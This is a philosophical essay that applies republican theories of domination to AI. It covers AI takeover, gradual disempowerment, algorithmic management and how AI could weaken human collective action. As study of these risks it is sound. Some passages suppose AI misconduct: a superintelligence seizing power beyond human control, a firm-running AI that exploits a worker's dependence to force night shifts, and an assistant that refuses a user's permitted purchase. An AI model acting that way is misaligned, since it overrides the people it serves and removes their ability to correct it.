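Sparrow could accept the conclusion about God and wish that no such being existed, which would be consistent but would lose him many readers. He could instead look for a relevant difference between God and the AI. Whether there is one depends on what makes power arbitrary. If power stops being arbitrary once something forces it to serve what is really good for people, God's perfect goodness might meet that condition, while an AI that merely happened to be friendly would still be a master. But Sparrow cannot easily use this difference, because he insists that people must be able to resist even power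 that serves their interests.

Sparrow would concede least by weakening the second premise, so that domination is always seriously bad but other considerations can outweigh it. He comes close to saying this already. He allows that in some circumstances people perhaps should agree to become an AI's pets, and he describes his conclusion as a strong reason against building superintelligence. Having a strong reason is compatible with Luck's examples, but it can't settle the matter alone, for instance if the AI were the only way to prevent a nuclear war.

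Luck has to give up the idea that more freedom is always better, and his two futures support him less than they seem to. In Pettit's account, basic liberties must be choices that everyone can enjoy together, so a liberty to exterminate one's neighbours could never be among them. An AI that could only prevent such attacks would arguably not take away any freedom that republicans want to protect. People could also have told the AI, before they became decadent, to block any unprovoked war, in which case its relation to them would be the same as Bob's to Andrea.

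But Andrea can have her keys back after a day, and the decadent humans would presumably still want their war the next morning. So in at least one kind of case, only a ruler beyond human control could prevent an atrocity. Anyone who wanted such a ruler would have to know it was good before giving it power that nobody could take back. Luck's definition of God includes goodness, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on how well its engineers had done their work. The parenting example has a similar weakness. Courts can punish parents who abuse their children, and the children eventually grow up. Neither protection would exist against a superintelligence that nobody could restrain or catch up with.

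### Domination or inferior standing

The image of the pet combines two complaints, that pets live under their owners' power and that they rank below their owners. The political philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in 2023 that the second is more basic. He calls it subordination, which means having the standing of an inferior in relation to another person. Pettit answered him in a paper for a New York University seminar in September 2026.

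Subordination is broader than domination in one way, because someone can be subordinate through having less influence or less unearned regard than others, even if nobody has power over them. It is narrower in another, because the people involved have to register the inequality. In Pettit's example, from Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If he felt only goodwill toward her, and perhaps even regretted his power, that would end her subordination but not his domination, because he would still have the power. Pettit therefore thinks the case for changing the law is much stronger if the complaint is domination rather than subordination.

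The two complaints also differ over who can be responsible. Kolodny thinks that only individual, natural persons can subordinate anyone, and that ranking a person below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. Pettit agrees about subordination but holds that collective bodies can dominate. Kolodny worries about the state because it ultimately consists of other people. He isn't writing about AI, but his view has the odd implication that if AI systems replaced every official, and no humans controlled them, citizens would no longer be subordinate to anyone in government. By the control test, they would have lost more power than ever. Kolodny allows that being subject to alien power may be objectionable, so he could still criticise such a state, but not on the ground he considers most important.

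Other philosophers treat inferior standing as part of domination itself. Andreas Schmidt argues that two perfectly matched gunslingers dominate each other, since either could shoot first. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, objects that if equals can dominate each other, domination means something very different from what most political philosophers have in mind. The dispute makes little difference in the case of a superintelligent ruler, whose power would be far greater than anyone else's. It matters more in Bales's case of humans whose well-protected weapons deter the AI systems around them. Each side might dominate the other on Schmidt's view, while neither would on MacRae's if their power were really equal.

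Domination is the better criterion for deciding whether people have lost power, because it can exist regardless of how anyone feels about it. Inferior standing is worth recording separately, especially where some humans own the AI systems that govern the rest.

Kolodny also objects that republicans worry about mere possibilities. He argues that other agents could always join forces against you, so on the republican view you can never escape domination. Pettit replies that an existing agent who can interfere with you already has power over you, however unlikely they are to use it. If such an agent doesn't exist but might come to, he says, you face only a risk, which should worry you in proportion to its probability.

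### A ruler that could not disobey

This distinction helps with the case that Sparrow found hardest, an AI that cannot act against human wishes. One way to build such an AI would be to deny it the means to do so. If a system could only recommend a budget, and human officials made all the payments and could easily ignore its advice, its own wishes would make no difference and it would not dominate anyone through the budget.

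The other way is to limit the desires the system can form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds that an agent's internal restraints reduce domination only if they "disable" it in the way a deep-seated neurosis might. Good character would not be enough, but a design that made the system unable to choose betrayal might be. Luck gives a reason to think such a system could still be an agent, since a decent person may be unable to form the desire to torture a child for fun but is still an agent. If the limit held, the system could not turn on people. Someone might still retrain it, or the limit might fail, and people would have reason to worry about this to the extent that it was likely.

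A design like this has to follow either people's interests or their wishes. If the designers wrote in a fixed account of human interests, they could lock in a mistake, as Sparrow worries. If the system followed people's wishes as they changed, people could correct it, but it would also have helped Luck's decadent humans attack the aliens. A rule to follow people's wishes would also have to cover inaction, because a system that could never act against what people wanted, but was free to stop working, could still cut off a town's food.

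People's wishes also conflict, so the system would need a way to decide whose to follow. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a personal assistant that refuses to let its user buy meat because its built-in norms forbid it. If this is coercion, the main coercers are the people who decided how to align the system, acting through it. Similarly, if a national AI system could not act against the wishes of the company that built it, the company's directors would rule the country.

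Even if the system answered to everyone, some people would lose each decision. Under Pettit's tough-luck test, the losers should have reason to think that a decision may simply have been bad luck, and not the work of a will hostile or indifferent to their interests. Suppose the system decides to build a prison beside someone's house. She can reasonably put the decision down to bad luck if she has an equal share in controlling the system and that control is effective, but not if the system takes its instructions from a few people who live elsewhere.

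## Domination without a master

The rulers considered so far include a superintelligence, a company's directors and a whole body of citizens, but gradual disempowerment may produce no ruler at all. Suppose the road that the town council wants to move runs past a food depot. The depot's owner follows its logistics software, which responds to the prices of forty other firms that follow software of their own. Moving the road would make the depot too expensive to run, and the town would go hungry. The road therefore stays where it is, and no person or firm chose that outcome or can change it.

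The residents have lost power, but it is hard to name anyone who now holds it. This is awkward for republican theorists because, on their standard view, "to be dominated is to have a master", as Lovett puts it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Masters and institutions

Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, calls the standard view dyadic because it holds that domination always involves two parties. The view rests on the idea that to complain of domination is to complain about other people. It makes no sense to resent a drought, even though it can ruin a farmer as thoroughly as a landlord can.

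Pettit and Lovett recognize that powerful people rarely get their power from physical strength alone. A nineteenth-century husband, for example, had power over his wife mostly because of marriage law. In their view, the law only enabled him to dominate her and did not itself dominate anyone. *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt 2015) reports a thought experiment that Lovett uses to defend this view. The slave owners on an island become convinced that slavery is wrong and leave for good without repealing the law that permits it. Lovett thinks it would make no sense to say that the former slaves are still dominated, since nobody is left who could interfere with them.

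Blunt replies by distinguishing the source of power from the site of domination. The source is where the power comes from, such as a gunman's gun or the institution behind a slave owner. The site is where the domination takes place, which can be in the dealings between two parties or in the system that sets the terms for those dealings. Pettit and Lovett allow that the source can be an institution, but they generally place the site between agents.

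Blunt thinks they are wrong about where domination lies. In his example, a gunman demands a passer-by's money or his life, and an accomplice is ready to hit the gunman with a rubber cosh if he shoots after being paid. The passer-by can now rely on the rule that paying will spare him, but he had no say in it. Blunt concludes that the system dominates him even though the gunman can no longer do as he likes. He says the same of an apartheid state whose courts enforce its laws impartially.

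These cases don't fully match the town's, because each has an identifiable author. In the town, nobody wrote the rule that keeps the road where it is. The gunman made his rule, and a white legislature could repeal its laws, so a defender of the dyadic view can say that the gunman or the legislature is the master.

### Bosses, markets and norms

The idea that a structure can dominate people grew out of criticism of industrial capitalism. In 1886 a writer in the *Journal of United Labor* complained that a few people owned the land and tools, so a worker could not produce anything "without giving himself a boss, or master". The political theorist Alex Gourevitch has revived this argument, which he attributes to nineteenth-century American "labour republicans". Bryan (2022) sets it out in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*. Workers can leave any particular employer, but they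 own no productive property and cannot live by theft or charity, so they have no reasonable alternative to working for somebody. They are therefore not free to refuse a master even before they sign a contract, when they do not yet have one.

Bryan judges whether an alternative is reasonable by a standard from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, under which an alternative is unacceptable if it is worse than the job and also particularly bad in itself. Going hungry would be unacceptable, so a worker whose only alternative is hunger is forced to take her job even if she loves it.

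Pettit and Lovett, by contrast, see a competitive labour market as a model of non-domination, because everyone's preferences together set the wage and a worker whose employer mistreats her can easily leave. Robert Taylor adds that grants of capital would let workers start their own firms. Bryan accepts that policies like this can give people reasonable alternatives, but argues that they are still dominated if they need others' cooperation or permission to produce anything.

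The difference between Bryan's test and Gourevitch's would matter a great deal in an automated economy, though Bryan isn't writing about AI. If the state paid every citizen a comfortable income while AI-run firms owned all the farms, mines and factories, nobody would have to find a boss any more, so the compulsion that worried the labour republicans would be gone. But a citizen who wanted to grow wheat would have to ask a firm for land, and by Bryan's test she would still be dependent.

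Karl Marx, as the political theorist William Clare Roberts reads him, thought that market forces dominate people in much the way a master does. A baker may believe that her street needs cheap plain bread, but if pastries are more profitable, she must bake pastries or lose her shop to someone who does. She can challenge her rivals by selling something better, but that only keeps the market going. On this reading, market forces dominate the owners of firms as well as their workers, which makes this the closest of these arguments to gradual disempowerment. A firm that wanted to keep people in charge of its decisions might lose to a rival that let AI make those decisions.

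Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, locates the structure in social norms. An ordinary mugger in a park has what she calls an opportunistic capacity to interfere, which disappears when someone who can stop him turns up. In a society that tolerates men mugging women, the capacity is robust. Even if a woman calls the police, they will do nothing. The mugger's power over her depends on peripheral agents, Gädeke's term for the police, the neighbours who blame her and everyone else who goes along with the norm.

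If a woman in that society avoided men altogether, Pettit would say that she only runs a risk of domination, since no particular man can interfere with her. Gädeke thinks she is already dominated, because she lives under norms that deny her equal standing and that she cannot shape. Hasan goes further and holds that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. Gädeke is more careful, holding that the system has no power beyond that of the people who sustain it day to day.

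### Cheap domination

If markets and norms can dominate people, it is hard to see who is not dominated. No individual can change the rules of English grammar or the world price of copper. If such arrangements count as domination, everybody was dominated long before AI and had no freedom from domination to lose. Philosophers call this the problem of cheap domination. The dyadic view has its own version, since any strong person could hit a weaker one and any crowd could gang up on somebody (the coalition problem).

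Gädeke answers that a system dominates only if it systematically empowers some people and disempowers others. Language usually does not dominate by this test, because every speaker has a part in changing what words mean. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that this account also undermines some of Kolodny's objections to republicanism.

The political scientist Clarissa Hayward proposes a similar filter in *Nobody to Shoot?* (2008), a written debate with Steven Lukes. She argues that students of power should look at constraints on freedom that are significant, unequal, social in origin and open to remedy. Her example is housing in older American cities. When middle-class white families moved to the suburbs, they took their taxes with them, and poor and Black residents were left with worse homes and schools. Few people would blame a family for moving,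 but decisions about zoning, investment and local taxation encouraged families to leave, and different decisions could change the effects.

Both filters work well for the cases they were designed for but badly for the loss of power by humanity as a whole, because each requires inequality. If all humans lost influence to the same degree, no group of people would be favoured over another, and the loss might not count under either filter even if it were the greatest in history. Treating AI systems as the favoured group would fit poorly with Gädeke's account, in which status is a practice among humans. Hayward also requires that the constraint be open to remedy, so a loss would stop counting once it became permanent. It would be better to ask whether people could have prevented the loss while it was happening.

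### Three descriptions of a warehouse

The economist Yanis Varoufakis describes warehouses where algorithms have replaced human managers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the software assigns work and generates standards, and it dismisses workers who miss them or cuts their hours. The workers typically have no way to contest these decisions. Suppose the software raises a packer's target from 100 parcels an hour to 110 and dismisses her when she manages only 104. There are at least three ways to describe her position.

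The simplest answer is that the software dominates her, because it controls her income and she has no control over the software. According to Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram would disagree. They argue that algorithms have no will and so cannot be dominating agents, and that replacing officials with algorithms could therefore reduce domination. For a whole society, this would mean that people could become freer as software took over the offices of state, even if they had no more say than before. Sparks and Jayaram limit this implication by adding a condition. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, the bank's officials must answer equally to citizens. Otherwise, the algorithm may "simply transmit the will of its creators".

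That condition points to another description, in which the owner dominates the packer through the software. The owner bought it, could lower the target and could give her the job back. If so, whoever can change the settings rules a society run by software, and people who want their power back know whom to confront.

But perhaps the owner cannot lower the target. Suppose the firm's profit margin is 4% of revenue. If a target of 100 would cost 1% of revenue, the owner can afford it and is choosing the faster pace. If it would cost 6%, the owner would go out of business, and a rival using the same software would take over the orders. We could then say that the market dominates both the owner and the packer. A whole society could be in this position, with every owner truthfully saying that competition left no choice, and replacing the owners would not change that.

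Lukes would not call this power. He holds that people have power only if they could act otherwise, and that anyone who can't do so merely passes on what the structure determines. He has good reason to be strict, because powerful people like to blame the system. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, federal officials blamed constitutional limits on sending in troops for their slow response. But a sheriff in Michigan sent help despite his governor's plea to wait for a formal request.

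The owner with the 6% problem may also have more power than it appears. He could join other owners and the packers in pressing for a legal limit on targets, which would bind his rivals too. Lukes counts the ability to make a difference in alliance with others as power. The market description is fully accurate only if they could not obtain such a limit, for instance because the firms are in many countries and no government can bind them all.

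### Claims that AI already dominates

Several writers argue that AI systems dominate people today. Hamilton argues this about advertising and social media, using the example of a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements for rings won't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. No advertisement has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid one, much as a slave anticipates a master's wishes. Hamilton also argues that the companies behind these algorithms can influence elections, and that they operate across too many borders and innovate too quickly for governments to hold them to account.

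The ring is a weak example, since a nuisance that someone can avoid by opening a different window hardly threatens a basic liberty. Influence over elections is much more serious, but the power Hamilton describes there belongs largely to executives and to foreign parties who use the platforms. His evidence therefore fits domination by people using software better than domination by the software itself.

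Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues more broadly that everyone in a modern digital society is dominated, because people's basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can effectively hold to account. Maas's examples come from health care, the courts and public benefits, where people cannot simply opt out. In the Netherlands, a system that helped officials decide on childcare benefits was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks.

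In a longer version in the thesis *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), Maas asks whom such a system dominates, and from when. It would be odd to say that it dominates a Dutch woman with no children just because she might have some one day. If it dominated only groups that were already oppressed, the domination would not be specifically digital. Maas traces the domination to an economic order that lets innovators release new systems before anyone has made rules for them. That leaves teachers and scriptwriters exposed to a product like ChatGPT, whether or not they belong to a disadvantaged group.

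The thesis is less clear about who dominates. It describes talk of technology dominating people as shorthand, and its summary places the power with developers and deployers. But according to a footnote, an algorithmic system can count as an agent because it changes state depending on whom it interacts with, which is also true of a lift. The claim that everyone is dominated also comes close to cheap domination, since nobody could opt out of the tax office before it had computers either. Maas's argument therefore depends on how far people can hold particular systems to account, which will differ between systems and countries.

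### What an AI master would have to be

The question of whether an AI system could itself be a master has a fairly definite answer on the dyadic view. For Pettit, a master has to be an agent that knows it can interfere, but it need not be human, or even an individual. An AI system would therefore have to meet four conditions:

1. It acts on goals of some kind, in the light of how it takes things to be.
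2. It can interfere at its own discretion, and does not merely carry out somebody else's decisions.
3. It registers that it has the means to interfere with the people concerned.
4. Those people cannot control how it uses them.

The warehouse software probably does not meet all four conditions. It compares a count of parcels with a target, and nothing in Varoufakis's description suggests that it registers the packer's dependence on her wages. A more capable system might run the whole firm. It could negotiate her contract, work out that she cannot afford to lose the job, and use this to get her to accept night shifts. If the shareholders saw only the quarterly profits and had no practical means of overruling it, the system would meet all four conditions. Like a company, it could do so without being conscious.

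*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sets a lower bar. It proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and execute trades with little human involvement. The proposal is about how the systems function and leaves open whether any AI is a person. It may be a sensible basis for regulation, but a system can greatly affect people without having any discretion over them, so being an actor in this sense is not enough to make it a master.

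If forty pricing systems respond to one another, the outcome may bind everyone, but this does not make them a single agent with a will, any more than shoppers become one when their purchases happen to drive up the price of eggs.

Structural accounts have the opposite gap. Gädeke sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien so powerful that it could dominate humans without anyone's support. A superintelligence that had seized power might be such a being. The dyadic view therefore suits AI takeover, which has a clear master, while the structural view suits gradual disempowerment, which people and firms sustain through what they buy, sell and tolerate.

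### Losing power to nobody

On the dyadic view, some of the losses in gradual disempowerment are not domination. If nobody can change what the depot and its forty trading partners do, the residents of the town have no master. They are still disenfranchised in Bales's sense if people everywhere else are in the same position, and they would also be incapacitated if the food stopped coming. A follower of Marx would say that the market dominates them. Both sides agree that the council cannot move the road, but they disagree about whether to call the residents' situation domination.

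In a variation on Lovett's island, the owners set machines to lock the harbour and hand out food according to the old slavery law before they leave, and their ship then sinks. Nobody alive can interfere with the islanders at will, so on Lovett's view nobody dominates them, although they cannot leave or change any of the rules. A test for disempowerment that starts by identifying a master would not count them as disempowered. In real cases it is still worth looking for a master, because one who can be found can sometimes be made to give power back.

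## Whether humanity can hold power as a group

A sceptic could accept everything said about masters, markets and norms and still object that humanity has never controlled its own course, so it has no such power for AI to take away.

### The objection from history

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argues in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong, so it is unclear what "losing control of our future" would mean. He points out that over the past ten thousand years farming displaced hunting and gathering, states grew more complex, slavery became common and social hierarchies hardened, without anyone deciding that these changes should happen. He also doubts that anyone chose the modern world or understood it as it arrived.

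Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, explains how a change can spread across the world without anyone choosing it. Farming produces more food per acre than foraging, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, so most people would probably have rejected the change if asked. But a band that refused to farm risked losing its land to one that did. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

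People today know far more than those foragers did, but they may not be much better at acting together. The economist Robin Hanson reports in *No One Rules The World* that his audiences often think a future can't happen if most people would dislike it, because those people would revolt. He replies that revolutions are rare and often fail, that majorities already dislike many features of the world, and that new technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough. Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design and media arts, told the Pew Research Center that humans have "rarely or never" been in charge of important decisions.

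If control means deciding where civilisation should go and then getting it there, the sceptic is right that humanity has never had it. But the rise of farming shows only that people didn't choose the outcome. People might still be able to undo an outcome that most of them have come to dislike, even if they never planned anything. To judge whether humanity has this ability, we need to know how billions of people without a leader could act together.

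### Why humanity is not a group agent

The most demanding way to hold power together is to form a group agent, an idea Pettit developed with the philosopher Christian List. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) describes a group agent as one whose members have organised themselves so that they reliably form common judgements, keep their purposes more or less coherent, and coordinate their efforts to pursue those purposes. A company can do this because its managers can settle disputes and keep people in line by promoting or dismissing them.

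Lovett and Pettit think a state is a group agent but its people are not, even in a democracy, because nothing reliably keeps the people's judgements or purposes consistent. Voting doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose humanity consisted of three equal blocs, and each voted on whether AI systems run power grids better than people, whether the better operator should always run the grid, and whether AI should run it. The first bloc answers yes, yes and yes. The second answers yes, no and no, and the third no, yes and no. Each bloc is consistent, but majorities hold that AI is the better operator, that the better operator should always run the grid, and that AI should not run it.

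A country has a parliament and courts to sort out such contradictions. Humanity has nothing comparable, since the United Nations represents governments and can rarely force powerful ones to act. So humanity is even further from being a group agent than a country's people are.

But people don't have to form a group agent to have power together. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) borrows an example from Pettit in which holidaymakers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble and form a chain to pull him out. They have no chairman and no rules, and none of them could reach him alone. Yet even before they form the chain, they are able to save him together. Simpson calls people who can act jointly in this way a team.

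People's actions can add up without making them a team. Shoppers move prices and drivers warm the climate, mostly without meaning to, but they can change these effects on purpose only if enough of them can act together.

### The coalition problem

If groups like this can have power, it is hard to say which groups don't. Dowding, in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, points out that for any person, some coalition of others could dominate her, which would mean that nobody has republican freedom. Pettit replies that only actual coalitions, not potential ones, dominate people.

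Simpson argues that this reply leads to a dilemma. Republicans hold that a state dominates its citizens unless they can control it, in the last resort by resisting it. When nobody is resisting, their power to resist belongs to a merely potential coalition. If potential coalitions have real power, citizens can control their government, but any crowd of strangers who could gang up on someone also dominates that person. If potential coalitions have no real power, the strangers don't dominate anyone, but the government dominates all its citizens because they can't control it.

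Simpson supports the first half with a story about a slave who has three masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with him, but any two together are. All three happen to be kind, but the slave would still be wise to keep them happy, as he would with one kind master, so Simpson concludes that they dominate him jointly. He proposes that a group has power to interfere if the interference would happen were every member willing to coordinate on it, with everything else held fixed.

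The same difficulty faces anyone who worries about human disempowerment. If a group had power whenever its members could act together, humanity could hardly ever lose it, since eight billion people could in principle always join forces to destroy the data centres. But if a group had to be organised to have power, humanity would have none to lose, because it is not organised.

### What people expect of one another

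In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) look for a standard between these two. In their model, two people can stop a third, B, from doing something, such as travelling freely through town, but only if they both act. Each loses c by acting. Stopping B is worth v₁ to one and v₂ to the other, so if both act, they end up with v₁ − c and v₂ − c. If only one acts, that person loses c and B carries on as before.

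Suppose v₁ and v₂ are both larger than c, and both people know this. There are then two plausible stable outcomes, one in which both act and one in which both stay at home, because each person does best by doing what they expect the other to do. The second outcome remains stable however large v₁ and v₂ are.

Ingham and Lovett therefore say that a group is able to frustrate someone's choice only if

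1. the person would give up the choice if the members acted together, and
2. the members would act together if they all wanted to stop the choice and cared enough.

A group that meets both conditions is a team. If a collective action problem makes the second condition fail, the group is a multitude and dominates nobody. The customers in a restaurant could block the door against a stranger, but in a healthy society each would expect to be acting alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a typical professor, whose students could in theory chase her out of the classroom, with a homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The diners can count on one another and on the staff to get rid of him. Lovett calls them a latent team, meaning people who are not organised but have solved, or are about to solve, their collective action problem.

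Simpson's test misses this difference because it starts from people who are already willing to coordinate. Wanting the same thing isn't enough to make them willing. Lovett and Pettit add that the members must be aware in common that they share the wish, so that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. They must also be aware in common of some strategy, such as a time and place to meet. Two people who live beside a park and would both like to attack a passing jogger normally have neither kind of awareness, and asking around would be risky for either of them.

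A team can have power over someone without dominating her, if that power is sufficiently constrained. Ingham and Lovett test this by asking whether anyone would behave differently if it became common knowledge that the holder would never use the power. A flatmate could lock someone in, but he would go to prison for it, and learning that he never would do it changes nobody's behavior. A husband's legal right to stop his wife from working fails the test. She may be certain that he won't use it, but employers may not be, so they don't try to recruit her and she has less reason to train. If everyone knew of his goodwill, and knew that everyone else knew, they would act differently. This strengthens the republican reply to Paley, who reduced freedom to a secure expectation of non-interference, because a power that the husband will never use can still deprive his wife of a career.

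On this account, citizens have popular control if they would make officials respect the law, by voting, protesting and petitioning, whenever enough of them wanted this strongly enough. They need not agree on a programme. Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, requires only that citizens share equally in disciplining the state, not that they command it collectively. But citizens do need suitable institutions and confidence that others will join in. Ingham and Lovett think that people under the traditional European monarchies were normally mere multitudes, even though revolution was always possible.

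Lovett and Pettit do not think popular control turns citizens into a mob that dominates each individual, because the norms that lead people to back a protester against a lawless government also lead them to condemn anyone who stirs up a crowd against a neighbour. This generalisation is too hopeful. In their own example, white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century knew they could rely on each other to throw out a Black customer, and people can have that habit while also being ready to resist a government. Still, a group can have the ability to resist a government without the ability to dominate an individual, and that is enough to escape Simpson's dilemma.

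The case of the three masters is harder. Lovett and Pettit grant that the slave may have good reason to fear masters who could easily team up, but say that until they can, he faces only a probability of domination. That distinction may matter little to the slave. But the case doesn't cast doubt on the point that matters for humanity's power, which is that a crowd's abilities depend on what its members expect of each other.

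### Thirty out of a hundred

Suppose the mayor of a town cancels an election. The town's trams have 100 drivers and need 71 of them to run, so a strike by 30 drivers stops the service, and the mayor then has to give in. Every driver wants the election back. Joining the strike costs a driver 1 unit, a day's wages, and taking part in a successful strike is worth 4 units to her. If q is the chance that the strike succeeds with her in it, she joins when

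4q − 1 ≥ 0,

that is, when she thinks the chance is at least 25%. (The 4 units come from taking part, so she can't get them by letting others strike. If she could, it would be even harder to reach 30.)

If she joins, the strike needs at least 29 of the other 99 drivers. Suppose every driver thinks each of the others will join with the same probability, independently of the rest.

| Chance that each other driver joins, as the drivers see it | Strikers needed | Chance of success if she joins | Result |
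|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | About 99% | Everyone strikes |
| 10% | 30 | Less than 1 in 10 million | Nobody strikes |
| 40% | 80 | Practically zero | Nobody strikes |
| Any | More than 100 | Zero | Nobody strikes |

In the first two cases the drivers have the same jobs, the same right to strike and the same wish for an election. They differ only in how many others they expect to strike, and this determines whether they can bring the election back. Caring more about the election would hardly help the drivers who expect few others to strike, since each would have to value success at over ten million days' wages before striking made sense.

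In the third case the company has bought driverless trams and needs only 21 drivers, so 80 must strike. The strike could still work if nearly everyone trusted nearly everyone else, but 21 hesitant drivers are now enough to defeat it, compared with 71 before. In the last case the company needs no drivers, so a strike would not stop any trams, however much the drivers trusted each other.

### Replacement and disrupted coordination

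AI could reduce collective power by replacing people whose refusal to cooperate can force a leader to back down, such as tram drivers, engineers and clerks, and in the extreme case soldiers and police. Job losses are a poor measure of this effect. Replacing a hundred of the town's illustrators with AI could ruin their careers without changing how many people it takes to make the mayor back down.

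AI could also reduce collective power by making it harder for people to know what others will do. Someone could fill the drivers' group chat with invented colleagues who all say they are going to work, or with so many false promises to strike that nobody believes the real ones. Software could identify the five drivers the others watch and offer each of them a promotion. Lovett and Pettit name two older methods, intimidating protesters and keeping people so content with "bread and circuses" that nobody expects anyone else to care. The second seems more likely in a comfortable world run by AI, because it could happen without anyone intending it.

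AI could also help people coordinate. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on whether anyone will ever deliberately steer history, says AI could improve both foresight and coordination. For example, an assistant that every driver trusted could collect promises to strike that took effect only once 30 drivers had made them. This would turn the second case in the table into the first, but it wouldn't help in the last case, where even all 100 drivers are too few. Better communication can restore people's expectation that others will join them, but it can't make a company need their work again, so replacement looks like the more serious threat.

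The essay also describes a danger from competition. A company today can spend some of its money on what its owners and employees value, partly because its rivals can't expand at will and also employ people with consciences. AI-run rivals might have neither limit. Any firm that put something else ahead of growth would then lose out in the market, even if its owners and staff had no trouble acting together.

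### Whose power counts

The tram drivers all lose power together. In other cases, a few people gain the power that everyone else loses. Whether that counts as human disempowerment depends on whether the definition is about the species or each person.

Three hypothetical worlds differ in who holds power. In the first, one woman rules everybody through AI systems that obey her. In the second, five firms, each with twelve directors, use AI to set the rules for everyone else. In the third, AI systems set rules that no human can change.

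Only the third world is clearly a case of disenfranchisement, which concerns humanity as a species. But Bales also says that a group who used AI to seize power would disempower all other humans, which treats people as individuals. Assadi's standard also concerns the species. He would count humanity as having chosen its future if some people had once set the aims of the AI systems that went on to run civilisation, even if those people were a dozen engineers choosing for all their descendants.

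| World | Has the species lost its influence? | Have most people lost theirs? |
|---|---|---|
| One human ruler | No | Yes |
| Five firms whose directors decide | No | Yes, unless others can check the firms |
| Five firms that competition leaves no choice | Arguably yes | Yes |
| No human ruler | Yes | Yes |

The firms need two rows because directors can hold office without deciding much. If each firm would fail as soon as it departed from its AI's advice, the result would be an evolutionary future, even with sixty humans nominally in charge. If the directors have a choice, sixty people rule the world, and everyone else's power depends on whether customers, workers or governments could still form a team against them. Lunenfeld thinks existing power structures are more likely to take control of AI from the start than AI is to take control by itself, so worlds like these deserve at least as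 much attention as the third.

Suppose the ruler of the first world dies without an heir, and her AI systems go on applying her last instructions. Under a definition based on the species, humanity would lose all its influence overnight, although nothing had changed for the other eight billion people. A definition based on each person avoids this, but a strict version would count most people as disempowered already, since hardly anyone today has a noticeable influence on civilisation. To detect a loss, a definition based on each person has to compare what people could do before and after, including what they could do together.

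Still, the first world differs from the third, where no human has any power to share. In the first, a human ruler can change her mind, and others might persuade her to share power, though she would have less need to do so than past rulers who depended on human helpers.

### What there is to lose

One reply to Garfinkel in the same discussion is that misaligned AI could make humanity lose its potential to control the future, which it can have even if it has never had actual control. But "potential" is too loose a term here. Every forager ten thousand years ago could in theory have refused to farm, but as *The Choice Transition* observes, hunter-gatherers didn't know how big the world was. They could not have been aware of a common wish, let alone a common strategy. Many bands lost their land and their lives to farmers, but the sceptic is right that humanity as a whole had no power over its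 course to lose in that period.

People have since corrected some outcomes that nobody chose. Nobody chose to make a hole in the ozone layer, but two years after scientists reported one in 1985, governments agreed on a treaty limiting the chemicals that caused it. People eradicated smallpox. Slavery, which is on Garfinkel's list of things that nobody decided on, is now illegal almost everywhere because people fought to abolish it. People could make these corrections without anyone steering civilisation as a whole, but they had to be able to see a result, object to it, and count on enough others to help change it. AI could take that ability away by the same means that defeated the tram drivers.

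How much of this capacity humanity has is less certain. Hanson's point that majorities put up with a great deal they dislike is still some reason for doubt. Ingham and Lovett's second condition implies that people have no power to lose where they would fail to act even if they all cared strongly. The capacity is probably greatest where one country can fix a problem by passing a law, and weakest where rival powers would all have to hold back at once. Assadi also warns that today's room for choice may not last. Modern societies can keep uncompetitive practices partly because they are far above subsistence and partly because technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate them. If growth and technological change slowed down, people could lose some of that room even if every AI system did as they asked.

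Garfinkel doesn't dismiss the worry either, but he would put it differently. One of his alternatives is that even the most powerful people might end up with unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them. He compares this to *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in a simulated world. Those humans may have no less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have much less control over their own lives.

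## Displacement from the economy

The tram drivers lost their hold over the mayor when the company stopped needing drivers. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to humanity as a whole. They published the argument in January 2025 and later presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML. It has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
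2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They act on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on their work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
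5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A rich industry can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If several systems drift at once, humans will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues would call this an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A woman who buys a coffee relies on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, none of whom has to care about her. They serve her because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much they benefit from the economy's need for human work because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

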